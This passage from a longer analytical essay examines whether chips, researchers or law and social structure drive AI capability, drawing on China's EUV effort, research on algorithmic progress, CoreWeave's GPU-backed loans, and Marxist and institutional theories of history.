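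Those recruits joined a secret project in Shenzhen that Reuters described in December 2025, citing people familiar with it. According to Jacobs's summary in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, a team that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype in early 2025 that fills nearly a whole factory floor. The team used parts from older ASML machines and from equipment made by Japan's Nikon and Canon, some of it bought at auction. Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved.

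The prototype produces EUV light, according to anonymous accounts, but no outside engineer has publicly examined it. As of October 2026 it had not produced a working chip, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

In a separate, more public effort, the start-up Langdao Silex displayed an EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair in autumn 2026 and said it produced more than 15 watts. A commercial machine needs about 500. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the company didn't switch it on, and nobody outside the company can verify its figures. The 15 watts also seems to be the power at the source, before light is lost on the way to the wafer. In 2012, early ASML machines had up to 11 watts left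 after most of those losses, and ASML and its suppliers took years to raise this to a useful level.

Optics may be even harder. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine must guide it with extremely accurate mirrors instead of lenses. The German firm Carl Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors, and each set takes months to manufacture and align. A Chinese institute got EUV light through its own optical system in early 2025, but Jacobs reports that the system is still much less accurate than Zeiss's.

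The materials scientist Ahn Jin-ho, in The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, doubts that money alone can solve such problems, and points out that Nikon and Canon once dominated lithography but never managed EUV. That evidence is weakened by the fact that American officials gave ASML access to national laboratories but denied it to Nikon. Ahn is more persuasive about how many things have to work together, from the mirrors to the hydrogen that keeps them clean.

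The comparison with Slater breaks down here because one man could understand a cotton mill, but no engineer understands every part of an EUV machine, which has more than 100,000 components from thousands of suppliers. Jacobs's *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality* says that people across this supplier network hold much of the know-how. Former ASML staff would know a good deal about how to assemble and adjust the machine, but not necessarily how Zeiss makes a mirror.

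Meanwhile, China's chipmakers use older deep-ultraviolet machines and print the finest layers in several passes. The Korea Herald puts most of their leading production at about 7 nanometres, at a higher cost than with EUV. If the estimate of 2030 is right, China's delay will be long but not permanent. It will print a chip with its own EUV machine about a decade after losing the chance to buy one, and mass production would come later.

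### Ideas that waited for hardware

In AI, people have often had ideas before they had the machines to carry them out. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Babbage lost such a lottery when he designed a general-purpose computer, the Analytical Engine, in 1837 but could not get parts made precisely enough to build it. Engineers rediscovered its main principles about a century later, when they had electronics.

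Hardware held back neural networks for decades. Researchers published backpropagation, the method used to train them, in 1963, 1976 and 1988, according to Hooker. By 1989 they had combined it with the type of network that later proved best at recognising images. But most computers ran on central processors, which worked through instructions largely one after another and repeatedly had to wait for data from memory. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The multiplications are simple and mostly independent, so a processor that does thousands at once is far faster.

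A few companies and universities built parallel computers in the 1980s and 1990s, but many of these machines suited the logic-based AI then in fashion, and none had enough customers to pay for continued development. Video games created a large market for parallel chips, because a game has to calculate the position and colour of huge numbers of points many times a second. Graphics processors, or GPUs, do these calculations in parallel. In the 2000s several research groups realised that GPUs could also train neural networks.

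In 2012, a neural network convinced the field by winning a contest to label photographs from a collection called ImageNet. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained it for five or six days on two Nvidia gaming cards. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. As another example of what GPUs changed, Hooker notes that a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later other researchers did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

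Sceptics can reasonably answer that the cards weren't the only new ingredient in 2012. ImageNet had more than a million labelled pictures because tens of thousands of people had been paid small sums to sort them online. In 2007, Nvidia had released software that made its processors much easier to program for work other than graphics. Hooker agrees that a breakthrough usually needs several things to go right at once, and that nobody can test which ideas would have won on different hardware.

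The repeated invention of backpropagation also supports part of Merton's account. Several people found it independently, as he would have expected, but it didn't change the field until others could use it. Merton had noticed that scientists often ignore a published finding until somebody rediscovers it. Researchers had a practical reason to ignore backpropagation, because deep networks performed poorly on the computers they had.

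Today's chips may be holding other ideas back. A new chip design costs tens of millions of dollars and takes two or three years, so designers optimise for methods that already have customers. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an attempt to help image-recognition systems cope with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on the specialised chips that most AI researchers use. Richard Sutton, an AI researcher whom Sastry and colleagues cite, thinks the most successful ideas since the 1950s have mainly been simple methods that improve with more computing. If he is right, faster hardware has helped some ideas much more than others.

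### How much better algorithms owe to scale

By a widely used estimate, better algorithms allowed a developer in 2023 to reach a given level of language-model performance with 1/22,000 of the compute it would have taken in 2012. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this gain came from. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much extra compute a model needed without each one.

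Small-scale experiments accounted for only a fraction of the gain. Most improvements individually cut the compute needed by less than half. Combining all the tested improvements, including the switch from LSTMs (the leading design before 2017) to transformers, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Published estimates for three untested improvements (mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text) raise the total to about 76.

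They then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach a modest level of performance, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer, and to reach a better one, 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the budget of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations:

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 scale |
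|---|---|
| Change from LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The gains in the top two rows depend on scale. Together they make up 88% of the total gain when measured in logarithms, which suit factors that multiply. The remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000 may come from better data or from improvements that nobody tested.

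Measured "algorithmic progress" can therefore come from buying chips as well as from new ideas. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, so a lab that adopted it in 2017 and then only bought more chips would have seen its measured efficiency relative to LSTMs rise every year. A group with few chips would have gained much less from the same paper than Google or OpenAI did.

The evidence for the large factors is indirect, because the biggest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters and everything at 2023 scale is extrapolated. The result also depends on how well Gundlach and colleagues tuned their LSTMs, though when they varied the key trend by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. DeepSeek-V3's training run was about 250 times as large as the 2023 budget in the table, so leading Chinese labs, unlike university groups, are well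 placed to benefit from such methods.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that the gains so far have favoured large scale, and they illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of a lab's algorithms and T is its training compute. Suppose A is 100. For a lab with T = 1,000, doubling A doubles capability, from 100,000 to 200,000. For a lab with T = 50, capability is 2,500 and doubling A adds nothing. But they suggest the pattern may have arisen because researchers expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods that would exploit it. With fixed compute budgets, researchers might have found methods that work better at small scale.

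### What a compute cap would have blocked

A method that is useful at large scale may have taken little computing to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 advances in training methods that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3, and estimates the computing used for each original paper's experiments. The table gives some of these estimates, with hardware converted to H100s at Barnett's rate of about 1,000 trillion operations a second per chip.

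| Advance | Purpose | Operations | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Network design behind today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Splits a model's weights, and the numbers used to update them, across the memory of many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Reduces slow transfers to and from memory | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |

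About half of the 36 advances would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Nine took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed only short tests, though sometimes on many chips at once. Barnett concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls probably don't slow it much in rival countries.

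These figures understate the compute used to develop the advances because they leave out failed experiments, earlier research and later tests at full scale, and cover only what companies with open-weight models disclosed. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. Excluding advances that took almost no computation, the compute per advance has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be about 10²⁴ operations, on roughly 1,000 H100s, and a cap of eight H100s would block far more advances.

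Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea whose benefits appear only at scale may look ordinary in a small test, and a lab that can't afford a large test may drop it. Barnett's count can't capture this difficulty. The transformer didn't face it, since it beat the best translation systems in the experiments that introduced it. Nobody knows how many ideas that failed small tests would have passed large ones.

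### What one more of each would have added

Every invention described here needed people who had learned from others, so invention does depend on organised communities. But that doesn't show that a lack of such communities limits invention now. We can test this by comparing what a little more of each input would have achieved. In 1789 Moses Brown had idle spinning machines, and one person who understood them would have helped him more than another dozen machines would. In 1990, a dozen more experts in backpropagation would still have had to work with the same slow processors.

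AI research in 2026 depends on both ideas and chips. Many useful advances still start with a small experiment, which mainly requires someone with a good idea. Testing that idea at the scale where it matters takes thousands of chips, so a lab without them may never find out which of its ideas work. Chips will matter even more relative to human researchers if AI systems take over more of the research.

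But having the chips doesn't give anyone the idea. Millions of people owned gaming cards before a few researchers trained neural networks on them. The transformer's inventors ran their experiments on single machines with eight Nvidia P100s, which many companies and universities could have bought in 2017. By Merton's reasoning, one of those other groups would probably have found the design before long, as long as enough people were looking.

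## How law turns chips into capital

A frontier lab needs far more chips than the transformer's inventors did. Google can pay for most of its chips out of profits, but smaller companies have to borrow. Lenders provide billions of dollars for machines they will never operate, because they expect courts to enforce their claims. This is the evidence for the social-structure view's premise that capital depends on law.

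### Three meanings of capital

"Capital" can mean equipment, such as a hall full of servers, invested money, or a legally protected claim on future income. People often switch between these meanings, and the argument about law mostly concerns the legal claim.

Suppose a company buys a chip for $30,000, and a customer signs a contract to rent it for three years at $15,000 a year after running costs. The equipment is one chip and the money invested is $30,000. At an interest rate of 10%, the claim on the customer is worth

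15,000/1.1 + 15,000/1.1² + 15,000/1.1³ ≈ $37,300

today. If a court then ruled that the customer could leave after one year, the claim would shrink to about $13,600, plus whatever the next customer might pay. The chip would still calculate as fast as before, and the company would still have spent $30,000.

### Pistor's theory of legal coding

Katharina Pistor, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that capital has two ingredients, an asset and its legal coding, by which she means the use of private law to give the asset the protections that make it capital. The asset can be almost anything, and in *Empire of Law*, the opening chapter of *The Code of Capital* (2019), she includes objects, claims, skills and ideas. Pistor thinks accounts like Marx's, which describe capital as a social relation, leave out the law and the state.

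Lawyers turn assets into capital with a small set of tools, mainly contract, property, collateral, trust, corporate and bankruptcy law. Pistor calls these "modules" because lawyers keep attaching the same ones to new assets. Many date from feudal times, when the most valuable asset was land. Lawyers later used them for companies, debts and patents, and now use them for AI chips.

The modules give an asset's holder four advantages.

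| Attribute | What the holder gets | Where it mainly comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | A place ahead of other people with claims on the same asset | Property, collateral and bankruptcy law |
| Durability | Protection that lasts, because fewer creditors can reach the asset | Corporate and trust law |
| Universality | Rights that bind strangers as well as the parties to a deal | Property and collateral law, and courts' willingness to enforce foreign law |
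| Convertibility | A way to exchange the asset for state money when private buyers disappear | Laws that let people transfer debts, and central banks' readiness to accept them |

Priority matters most when a debtor can't pay everyone. Suppose a cloud company fails while it owes $80 million to a lender with a secured claim on its chips and $40 million to suppliers with no such claim. The chips sell for $60 million and its other assets for $20 million. The lender takes the $60 million from the chips and is still owed $20 million. It shares the money from the other assets with the suppliers in proportion to their unpaid claims, and gets about $6.7 million. The lender recovers 83% of what it was owed and the suppliers recover 33%. Without priority, each would recover 67%, so the secured claim shifts about $13 million from the suppliers to the lender.

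The state has to back these rankings because the losers won't always give way voluntarily. But it doesn't have to write the contracts, or even supply the law that governs them. Pistor describes in *Capital's global rule* (2019) how companies choose the legal system that suits them, often that of Delaware, Britain or the Netherlands, and rely on other countries' courts to recognise the choice. English law and New York law dominate global finance.

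Pistor makes the modest claim that most private fortunes would not last long without a state to enforce their owners' rights, and the bolder claim that legal coding accounts for the value of assets. The bolder claim is plausible for a patent, which exists only in law, but less so for a chip, which would still do useful calculations if every court closed.

### Veblen's argument about shared knowledge

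The American economist Thorstein Veblen (1908) had a different explanation of why owning equipment pays. In *On the Nature of Capital*, he begins with a community's shared knowledge of how to make and use things, which is far too large for one person or family to preserve. A machine is productive because its makers and operators draw on this knowledge. To people who didn't know how to use it, the machine would be little better than raw material. Veblen's example is the polished flint axe, which was vital in Stone Age Denmark but became obsolete after people learned to work metal, even though the flint was as hard as ever.

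Veblen explains why the owner of the machine collects the income when the knowledge belongs to everybody. For most of history, he argues, people could make the few tools they needed. Once production required more equipment than one person could build, the equipment's owner could "corner" the shared knowledge, because nobody could apply it without the owner's permission. The owner of a large data centre is in this position today, because a frontier lab can do little with published methods if it has no chips.

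Owners can also profit by holding equipment back, since scarcity raises prices. Veblen regarded this power to withhold as part of what an owner buys. CoreWeave is an American cloud company that rents Nvidia chips to AI developers. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports its chief executive as saying that it could have sold all its capacity to waiting customers in November 2026 but chose to keep some in reserve. Veblen might have seen this as waiting for a better price, though a cloud company can have other reasons to keep spare machines.

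Veblen and Pistor disagree about whether scarce equipment or law comes first. In Veblen's history, property rights become definite after equipment has become large and scarce enough to be worth controlling. Pistor starts with the law, which can make capital out of a promise. Veblen gives the chip view some support, because he explains how control of a scarce machine becomes control over knowledge that the owner never produced. But he also saw that owners could not monopolise work that needed little equipment, such as housekeeping. The nearest equivalent in AI is a small open-weight model that people can run on their own computers.

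### An $8.5 billion loan against chips

In March 2026 a CoreWeave subsidiary arranged to borrow up to $8.5 billion, mainly to buy chips and related equipment for one customer contract. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion back the debt. The main terms appear in CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice the company had to file with the US securities regulator.

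CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, a Delaware company, borrows the money and buys the servers. CoreWeave owns it through at least one other company. This separates the chips from CoreWeave's other affairs, so if CoreWeave failed, its general creditors would have no direct claim on the subsidiary's chips. Low earnings from the chips would not by themselves let the lenders collect from CoreWeave, because its guarantee covers only specified "bad acts". Pistor describes banks using separate companies in a similar way to turn expected payments into collateral.

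The customer can use the chips under its contract, and its payments fund repayment of the loan. The subsidiary can draw on the loan until June 2027 and must repay it by 31 March 2032. It pays interest at either 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans against US government bonds, or a fixed rate of about 5.9%. From the middle of 2027 at the latest, its income available for debt payments must be at least 1.15 times the interest and principal due. As the owner, CoreWeave can profit only from what is left after the lenders are paid.

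A missed payment counts as a default, and so do bankruptcy, a change of control, a default on certain other debts, and serious trouble with an important contract. The lenders have a secured claim on nearly everything the subsidiary owns, and CoreWeave has also pledged all the shares in it. After a default, lenders with both kinds of security can usually either sell the machines or take over the whole subsidiary. Taking it over would often be worth more, because the customer's contract would come with the chips. But the lenders are banks and investment funds, so they would still have to find people to run the data centre, as Veblen would have expected.

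For this to work, the borrower has to hold the customer's promise to pay. In another of its financings, CoreWeave signed a service contract with OpenAI in its own name and then assigned the part covering one project to the borrowing subsidiary, according to an exhibit to CoreWeave's annual report. That gave the subsidiary the right to OpenAI's payments under that part of the contract.

Moody's rated the $8.5 billion loan A3. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) calls it the first loan of its kind with an investment-grade rating, meaning rating agencies consider default unlikely. The rating opens the market to cautious investors. Blackstone's credit and insurance business was the lead investor. The loan has most of the attributes on Pistor's list. Convertibility is the weakest, because lenders can often sell their share of such a loan to other investors, but no government has promised to buy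 it if those investors stop buying.

### The same legal structure at three prices

CoreWeave arranged two smaller loans against chips later in 2026, and paid more for each.

| Month | Maximum amount | Interest above SOFR | Customers behind the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $8.5 billion | 2.25 points | One, reportedly Meta |
| May | $3.1 billion | 4.50 points | Two large companies without investment-grade ratings |
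| August | $2.6 billion | 5.50 points | A mixed group, with contracts averaging about three years |

Friedman notes in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* that the March and May loans had the same lead banks and the same kind of borrowing subsidiary. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) gives the rate on the May loan. If CoreWeave drew that loan in full, the extra 2.25 points would cost it about $70 million a year. Moody's rated the May loan Ba2, which is below investment grade.

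The two groups of lenders had similar legal protection, so the difference in price probably came mostly from who had promised to pay. This counts against Pistor's bolder claim. Contract law gives a lender the right to sue a customer who doesn't pay, so a defender could reply that the customer's promise also depends on law. But that right is worth much less if the customer has no money. Market conditions may also explain some of the difference, since the loans were seven weeks apart.

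### How much money is involved

Nvidia's data-centre sales come to about $430 billion a year at the rate of the quarter to October 2026. That figure excludes buildings, electricity, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. CoreWeave alone expects to invest $37–39 billion in 2026.

Much of CoreWeave's money is borrowed. It owes about $47 billion, roughly three and a half times the revenue it expects for the year, according to Gulf News. CoreWeave (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion and an operating profit of $207 million, but net interest of $846 million left it with a net loss of $709 million. It also had a backlog of about $132.5 billion in revenue that customers had committed to. The lenders are betting that the company can build the capacity and that its customers will be able to pay for it.

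Loans that give the lender no claim on particular chips have become more expensive. CoreWeave's finance chief ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current interest rates. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst who calls the company "a structurally challenged business". CoreWeave expects customers to pay it about $9 billion in advance payments and deposits within three months. Its chief executive said that such payments, along with hardware partners such as Nvidia, should fund most of its spending in 2027. CoreWeave's chip suppliers and customers are therefore becoming its financiers too.

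### Law can't make a scarce chip exist

One objection to the social-structure view is that law can decide who gets a chip but can't produce one. Suppose the world's packaging plants can finish 1,000 chips this year, and buyers have $30 million to spend on them. If lenders offer the buyers another $6 million, the average price can rise from $30,000 to $36,000, but there will still be only 1,000 chips.

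Pistor could accept this without giving up her theory, which explains how assets become lasting private wealth. She says that land produces food and shelter without any legal coding. A defender of the wider social-structure view needs a stronger reply, and the best one is that law helps pay for next year's chips. Nvidia has promised its suppliers $390 billion. A memory manufacturer that can rely on such a promise can borrow against it to build a factory before anyone has bought the memory.

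This reply works better over a decade than over a year. Factories take years to build, and money and contracts can't quickly replace missing skill, as China's long effort to make an EUV machine shows. This year's chip supply limits what lenders and lawyers can achieve, though their earlier decisions helped make it as large as it is.

### Chips lose value whatever their legal protection

Land can secure a family's wealth for centuries, but a chip may be out of date in a few years. Durability, in Pistor's sense, protects an owner from other claimants, but it doesn't stop a better chip from making the owner's chip less valuable. Veblen made the same point about machines in general. When a new process replaces an old one, the old machine goes to the "junk-heap", however good its owner's title.

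A defender can answer that lenders rely on the customer's contract, not on the chip holding its value, and that they arrange to get their money back early. The March loan runs for six years, but its fixed rate is based on the average dollar being outstanding for only 3.14 years. The May loan agreement includes a schedule of how much value the GPUs are expected to lose.

The August loan is riskier because it lasts about two years longer than the average customer contract behind it. Suppose a company borrows $100 million for five years at 10% and repays $20 million of principal each year. In the first year it pays $30 million including interest. With a cushion like the March loan's, it would need to earn $34.5 million after running costs. When a three-year contract ends, the company still owes $40 million and must pay $24 million in the fourth year. To do that, it needs to rent out the ageing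 chips for about 70% of what they earned at first.

CoreWeave (2026) presents the length of the August loan as a sign that lenders are confident about long-term demand. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) stresses the risk that customers won't renew and that others won't pay as much. So far the market has moved in the lenders' favour, with CoreWeave reporting that rents for its older Ampere and Hopper chips rose by 30–50% in a single quarter of 2026. That is the company's own figure from a time of shortage, and rents could fall again if supply catches up.

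The objection is therefore right that chips become obsolete, but it misses what lenders value. Although law can't prevent obsolescence, it lets borrowers and lenders agree in advance who will bear the loss. In the August loan, the lenders charged for taking on more of that risk.

### China accumulated capital under different law

China is the hardest case for Pistor's argument. Its economy grew rapidly for nearly three decades before a 2007 law set out detailed protection for private property. Urban land still belongs to the state. If capital depends on the kind of law that New York and London lawyers practise, it is hard to explain how China built so many factories.

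Part of a reply is in Pistor's own text, where she writes that wealthy people in places with weak legal institutions guard their assets by force, move them into foreign bank accounts, or code them in foreign law. Some of China's largest technology companies used foreign law. Alibaba's parent company, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands and sold shares in New York in 2014. China also codes assets in its own law. Developers buy fixed-term rights to use state land, and banks accept those rights as collateral.

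A defender could add that the theory requires a state that will enforce some people's claims ahead of others', but that the state need not be liberal. Chinese officials and state banks did much of this enforcement before there were statutes to cover it. But this defence makes the theory hard to test, because almost any growing economy will fit it if an official's informal promise counts as legal coding.

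China's history shows that a country can accumulate capital, in the sense of equipment, on a huge scale without first adopting Western property law. It is weaker evidence against the claim that private owners need enforceable law to keep their wealth, sell it to strangers and borrow against it. For AI, the equipment may matter more. A government that owned chips and assigned them to labs by decree could train a frontier model without loan contracts, although it would still need obedient officials and skilled engineers.

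### Who controls a mortgaged chip

Suppose CoreWeave wanted to take the chips behind the March loan away from Meta and give them to another lab. Its subsidiary owns the chips, and its technicians could presumably cut off Meta's access in an afternoon. But that would probably break its contract with Meta, and a serious problem with an important contract can put the loan in default. The lenders could then try to seize the chips or the whole subsidiary. CoreWeave therefore has little practical power to reassign the chips unless Meta and the lenders agree.

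Meta decides what the chips compute as long as it pays and keeps to the contract. It also has some power over CoreWeave's future, because the loan depends on Meta's payments. The lenders have first claim on the subsidiary's income, but they can intervene only after a default. A change of control counts as a default, so they also have some say over who owns the subsidiary. They have no obvious say over which models Meta trains, and little reason to want one while the payments arrive.

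Courts settle disputes between these parties only after somebody sues, and a lawsuit can take years. A two-year case would take up a third of the loan's term and a large part of a chip's useful life. Whoever runs the machines during the case gets most of their useful work, even if that party loses. The chip view is stronger on this point, because physical possession matters more for chips than for land, which will still be useful when the judge rules.

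Control is less divided when a company buys chips with its own profits and uses them to train its own models, as Google does. No lender can take those chips after a bad quarter, and no outside customer has a right to them. Google still relies on courts and police to protect its ownership, but it needs permission from far fewer people to change what the chips are doing.

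## Whether technology or social structure comes first

Courts and police protect Google's ownership of its chips, but a supporter of the chip view can ask why a society has the courts and property law it does. Karl Marx thought that property and law take the form they do largely because it suits the technology of the time. If he was right, technology shapes the arrangements that the social-structure view treats as basic. People who think technology drives history cite a preface Marx published eight years before *Capital*, while their opponents, who trace machines back to the organisation of work, cite *Capital* itself.

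### Marx's Preface of 1859

Marx summarised his theory of history in about a page of *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859). Productive forces are the tools, materials, labour power and technical knowledge that people use to produce things. Relations of production determine who has effective power over those forces and the people who work with them. Marx held that these relations are "appropriate to a given stage" in the growth of the forces, and that law and politics rest on the relations as a building rests on its foundation. In his account, the relations help the forces develop for a while but eventually become "fetters", and a period of revolution begins. He added that no social order ends until it has developed all the productive forces it has room for.

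Sayer (1987) points out in *The Violence of Abstraction* that Marx left most of his main terms undefined here, or defined them in terms of one another, so readers have drawn very different theories from the same page. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to a blunter remark by Marx, who paired the hand-mill with feudal lords and the steam-mill with industrial capitalists. Someone who thinks this way today might pair the giant data centre with the giant technology company.

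### Cohen's reconstruction

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the most careful defence of this side of Marx in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). Levine and Wright (1980), in *Rationality and Class Struggle*, criticise the book but first set out its argument in five steps:

1. A given level of productive forces is compatible with only some relations of production.
2. Productive forces tend to develop, because people face scarcity and are rational and clever enough to reduce it.
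3. Given enough time, the forces outgrow the relations around them.
4. People then change the relations, because keeping them would cost too much in lost progress.
5. The new relations are the ones that best suit further development.

The first step can't establish whether technology or social structure comes first, because each can rule out the other. Cohen's example is slavery in a society with computers. Workers educated enough to run the computers would revolt successfully, so advanced technology rules out slavery, and slavery also rules out advanced technology. The second step puts technology first, because Cohen thinks productive forces have a lasting tendency to develop and relations of production have no such tendency of their own.

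Cohen counts skill and usable scientific knowledge as productive forces, alongside machines. An AI researcher's knowledge of how to rescue a failing training run is therefore a productive force, as are the chips used for the run. Her employer's power over her work is a relation of production. So even if Cohen was right that productive forces come first, the chip view wouldn't follow, because talent would come first along with hardware.

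### How an effect can explain its cause

Cohen's fifth step seems to run backwards in time, since it explains why relations exist by what they later do for technology. Biologists face the same puzzle when they explain a bird's hollow bones by saying that hollow bones help it fly. The bird's flying didn't produce its bones. The explanation is that hollow bones would have helped its ancestors fly, which was true before any of them had such bones. Philosophers call this a functional explanation. Cohen's version has two parts:

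- At a certain time it is true that, if relations of type R existed, productive forces would develop further.
- Because this is true, relations of type R come about or survive.

In birds, natural selection connects the two parts. For societies, Cohen relied mainly on people's choices, and OpenAI's legal history shows on a small scale how that could work. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited profit, explaining that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. In 2025 it turned the subsidiary into an ordinary profit-making company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit form had made it hard to raise money for compute, so its leaders chose a form that made it easier.

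They could choose it, however, because American law already offered such forms and investors were used to them. Nobody chooses a whole economic system from ready-made options like this. Chibber (2011) makes this objection to Cohen in *What Is Living and What Is Dead in the Marxist Theory*, and adds that people who benefit from existing relations will organise to keep them even if they are bad for technology.

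*Analytical Marxism* (Roemer, 1986) describes a related disagreement between Cohen and the social theorist Jon Elster. Elster thought a functional explanation explained nothing until someone supplied the mechanism, while Cohen thought it could be sound before anyone knew the mechanism. Cohen's position is reasonable when a pattern is very well documented, as the fit between animals and their surroundings was before Darwin. But economic systems have changed only a few times in history, so the lack of a mechanism is a more serious problem for explanations of those changes.

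### Powers instead of rights

Marx thought the economic structure explains the law. This explanation would be circular if the economic structure consisted of legal rights. Cohen avoids the circle by defining ownership as real power over a thing rather than a legal right in it. Sayer thinks this answers the objection, at least at first sight. On Cohen's definition, a company owns a chip if it can decide what the chip computes and keep other people from using it. Cohen can then say that property law exists because it makes such powers more secure.

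A lab with smuggled chips fits this definition well. CoreWeave's mortgaged chips are harder to fit, because what the company can do with them depends on how it expects lenders and judges to enforce its contracts. If nobody expected those contracts to be honoured, it would be unclear who had power over the chips. One can probably describe who controls a guarded object without mentioning law, but not who controls an object with an owner, a tenant and a mortgage lender. For financed chips, this favours Pistor's view that legal coding is part of what capital is.

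### Property before technology

According to Roemer, the historian Robert Brenner takes a position almost opposite to Cohen's. Brenner argues that property relations have to change before technology can develop much. His main evidence comes from Europe after the fourteenth-century plague known as the Black Death. As Chibber summarises it, the plague made labour scarce across the continent, and farmers everywhere used broadly similar methods, but the struggle between lords and peasants ended differently in each region.

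| Region | Outcome of the struggle |
|---|---|
| France | Peasants kept their rights to the land |
| Europe east of the Elbe | Lords forced peasants into a new serfdom |
| England | Peasants escaped serfdom, but lords gained full ownership of much of the land |

An English tenant had to pay a competitive rent or lose the farm, so he had to produce as cheaply as his neighbours, and better methods helped him do it. A French peasant with secure land was under much less pressure, and an eastern lord could demand more work from his serfs instead. The three regions had the same level of technology, so it can't explain why they developed differently. Brenner attributes the difference to the power of the lords, who were stronger in England than in France but weaker than in the east.

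Ellen Meiksins Wood, a political theorist, also denied that people have a general drive to improve technology. She thought the pressure to do so came from capitalism, because it makes producers compete to survive. In *The separation of the economic and the political in capitalism*, she argues that capitalism also takes decisions about who controls production out of politics and treats them as purely economic. Until recently, Nvidia's decisions about which customers got scarce AI chips were an example. They affected which labs could compete, but few people outside the industry saw them as political.

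Cohen could answer that capitalism eventually spread to France and eastern Europe too, so the more productive system won. But Chibber shows that much depends on how strong the claim about technology is. A technology that is compatible with only one set of relations explains which set people end up with. If it is compatible with three, it only narrows the outcome to those three, and political struggle explains which one wins. Present AI hardware looks more like the second case, since American corporations, Chinese companies under Communist Party supervision and state-owned Gulf companies all use similar Nvidia processors. One of these arrangements may prove much better than the others at developing AI, but nobody has shown that it will drive them out.

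### Wanting a change and being able to make it

Levine and Wright accept that people often have an interest in better technology, but they object that an interest doesn't give a group the capacity to act on it. By capacity they mean the organisation, ideas and material resources that a class can use in a struggle. They suggest that most feudal peasants would have preferred to live with neither lords nor technical progress than to have slow progress under lords who took part of the harvest. The peasants couldn't get what they preferred, so the lords' interests shaped how farming developed. Lords needed revenue and weapons to fight one another, which gave them a reason to improve agriculture.

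Even people who could win may decide the struggle isn't worth it, or leave the risks to others and share in the benefits later. New technology can also weaken the group Marx expected it to strengthen. Levine and Wright mention that better telecommunications and transport helped companies spread production around the world, which made it harder for workers to organise.

AI workers differ widely in their capacity to act together. OpenAI's staff could make their board back down because they worked for one company, knew one another and had been offered jobs elsewhere. The people who write and rate training examples also do work that the models depend on, but many work remotely for contractors in different countries and would find it much harder to coordinate.

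The same objection applies to governments. The US government had an interest in stopping Megaspeed's suspected diversion of chips and the legal power to list the company, but its departments couldn't agree on listing it. If advocates of the chip view argue from what a government could do with its leverage, they also have to explain why officials would manage to use it.

### Institutions or schooling

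Economists outside Marxism have argued about a similar question. In 2001 Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson set out to show that secure property rights make countries richer. Rich countries can also afford better courts, so a simple comparison would not show which caused the other. They used historical death rates among Europeans in 64 former colonies instead. They argued that colonizers set up governments mainly to extract wealth where many Europeans died of malaria and yellow fever, and brought institutions that protected property where Europeans could settle in large numbers. The old death rates predict both how well countries protect investors today and how rich they are.

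Edward Glaeser and three colleagues replied in 2004 that settlers also brought their own skills and schooling, so the death rates can't separate the effect of what the settlers knew from the effect of the laws they made. They also objected to the measure of property rights, because a dictator who chooses to leave investors alone can score as well on it as a government that has to obey the law. They think human capital, meaning people's skills and education, is the more basic cause of growth. South Korea fits their account, since it grew quickly under a dictatorship and became a democracy later. In 2012 David Albouy questioned the data, because 36 of the 64 death rates came from outside the country they were supposed to describe.

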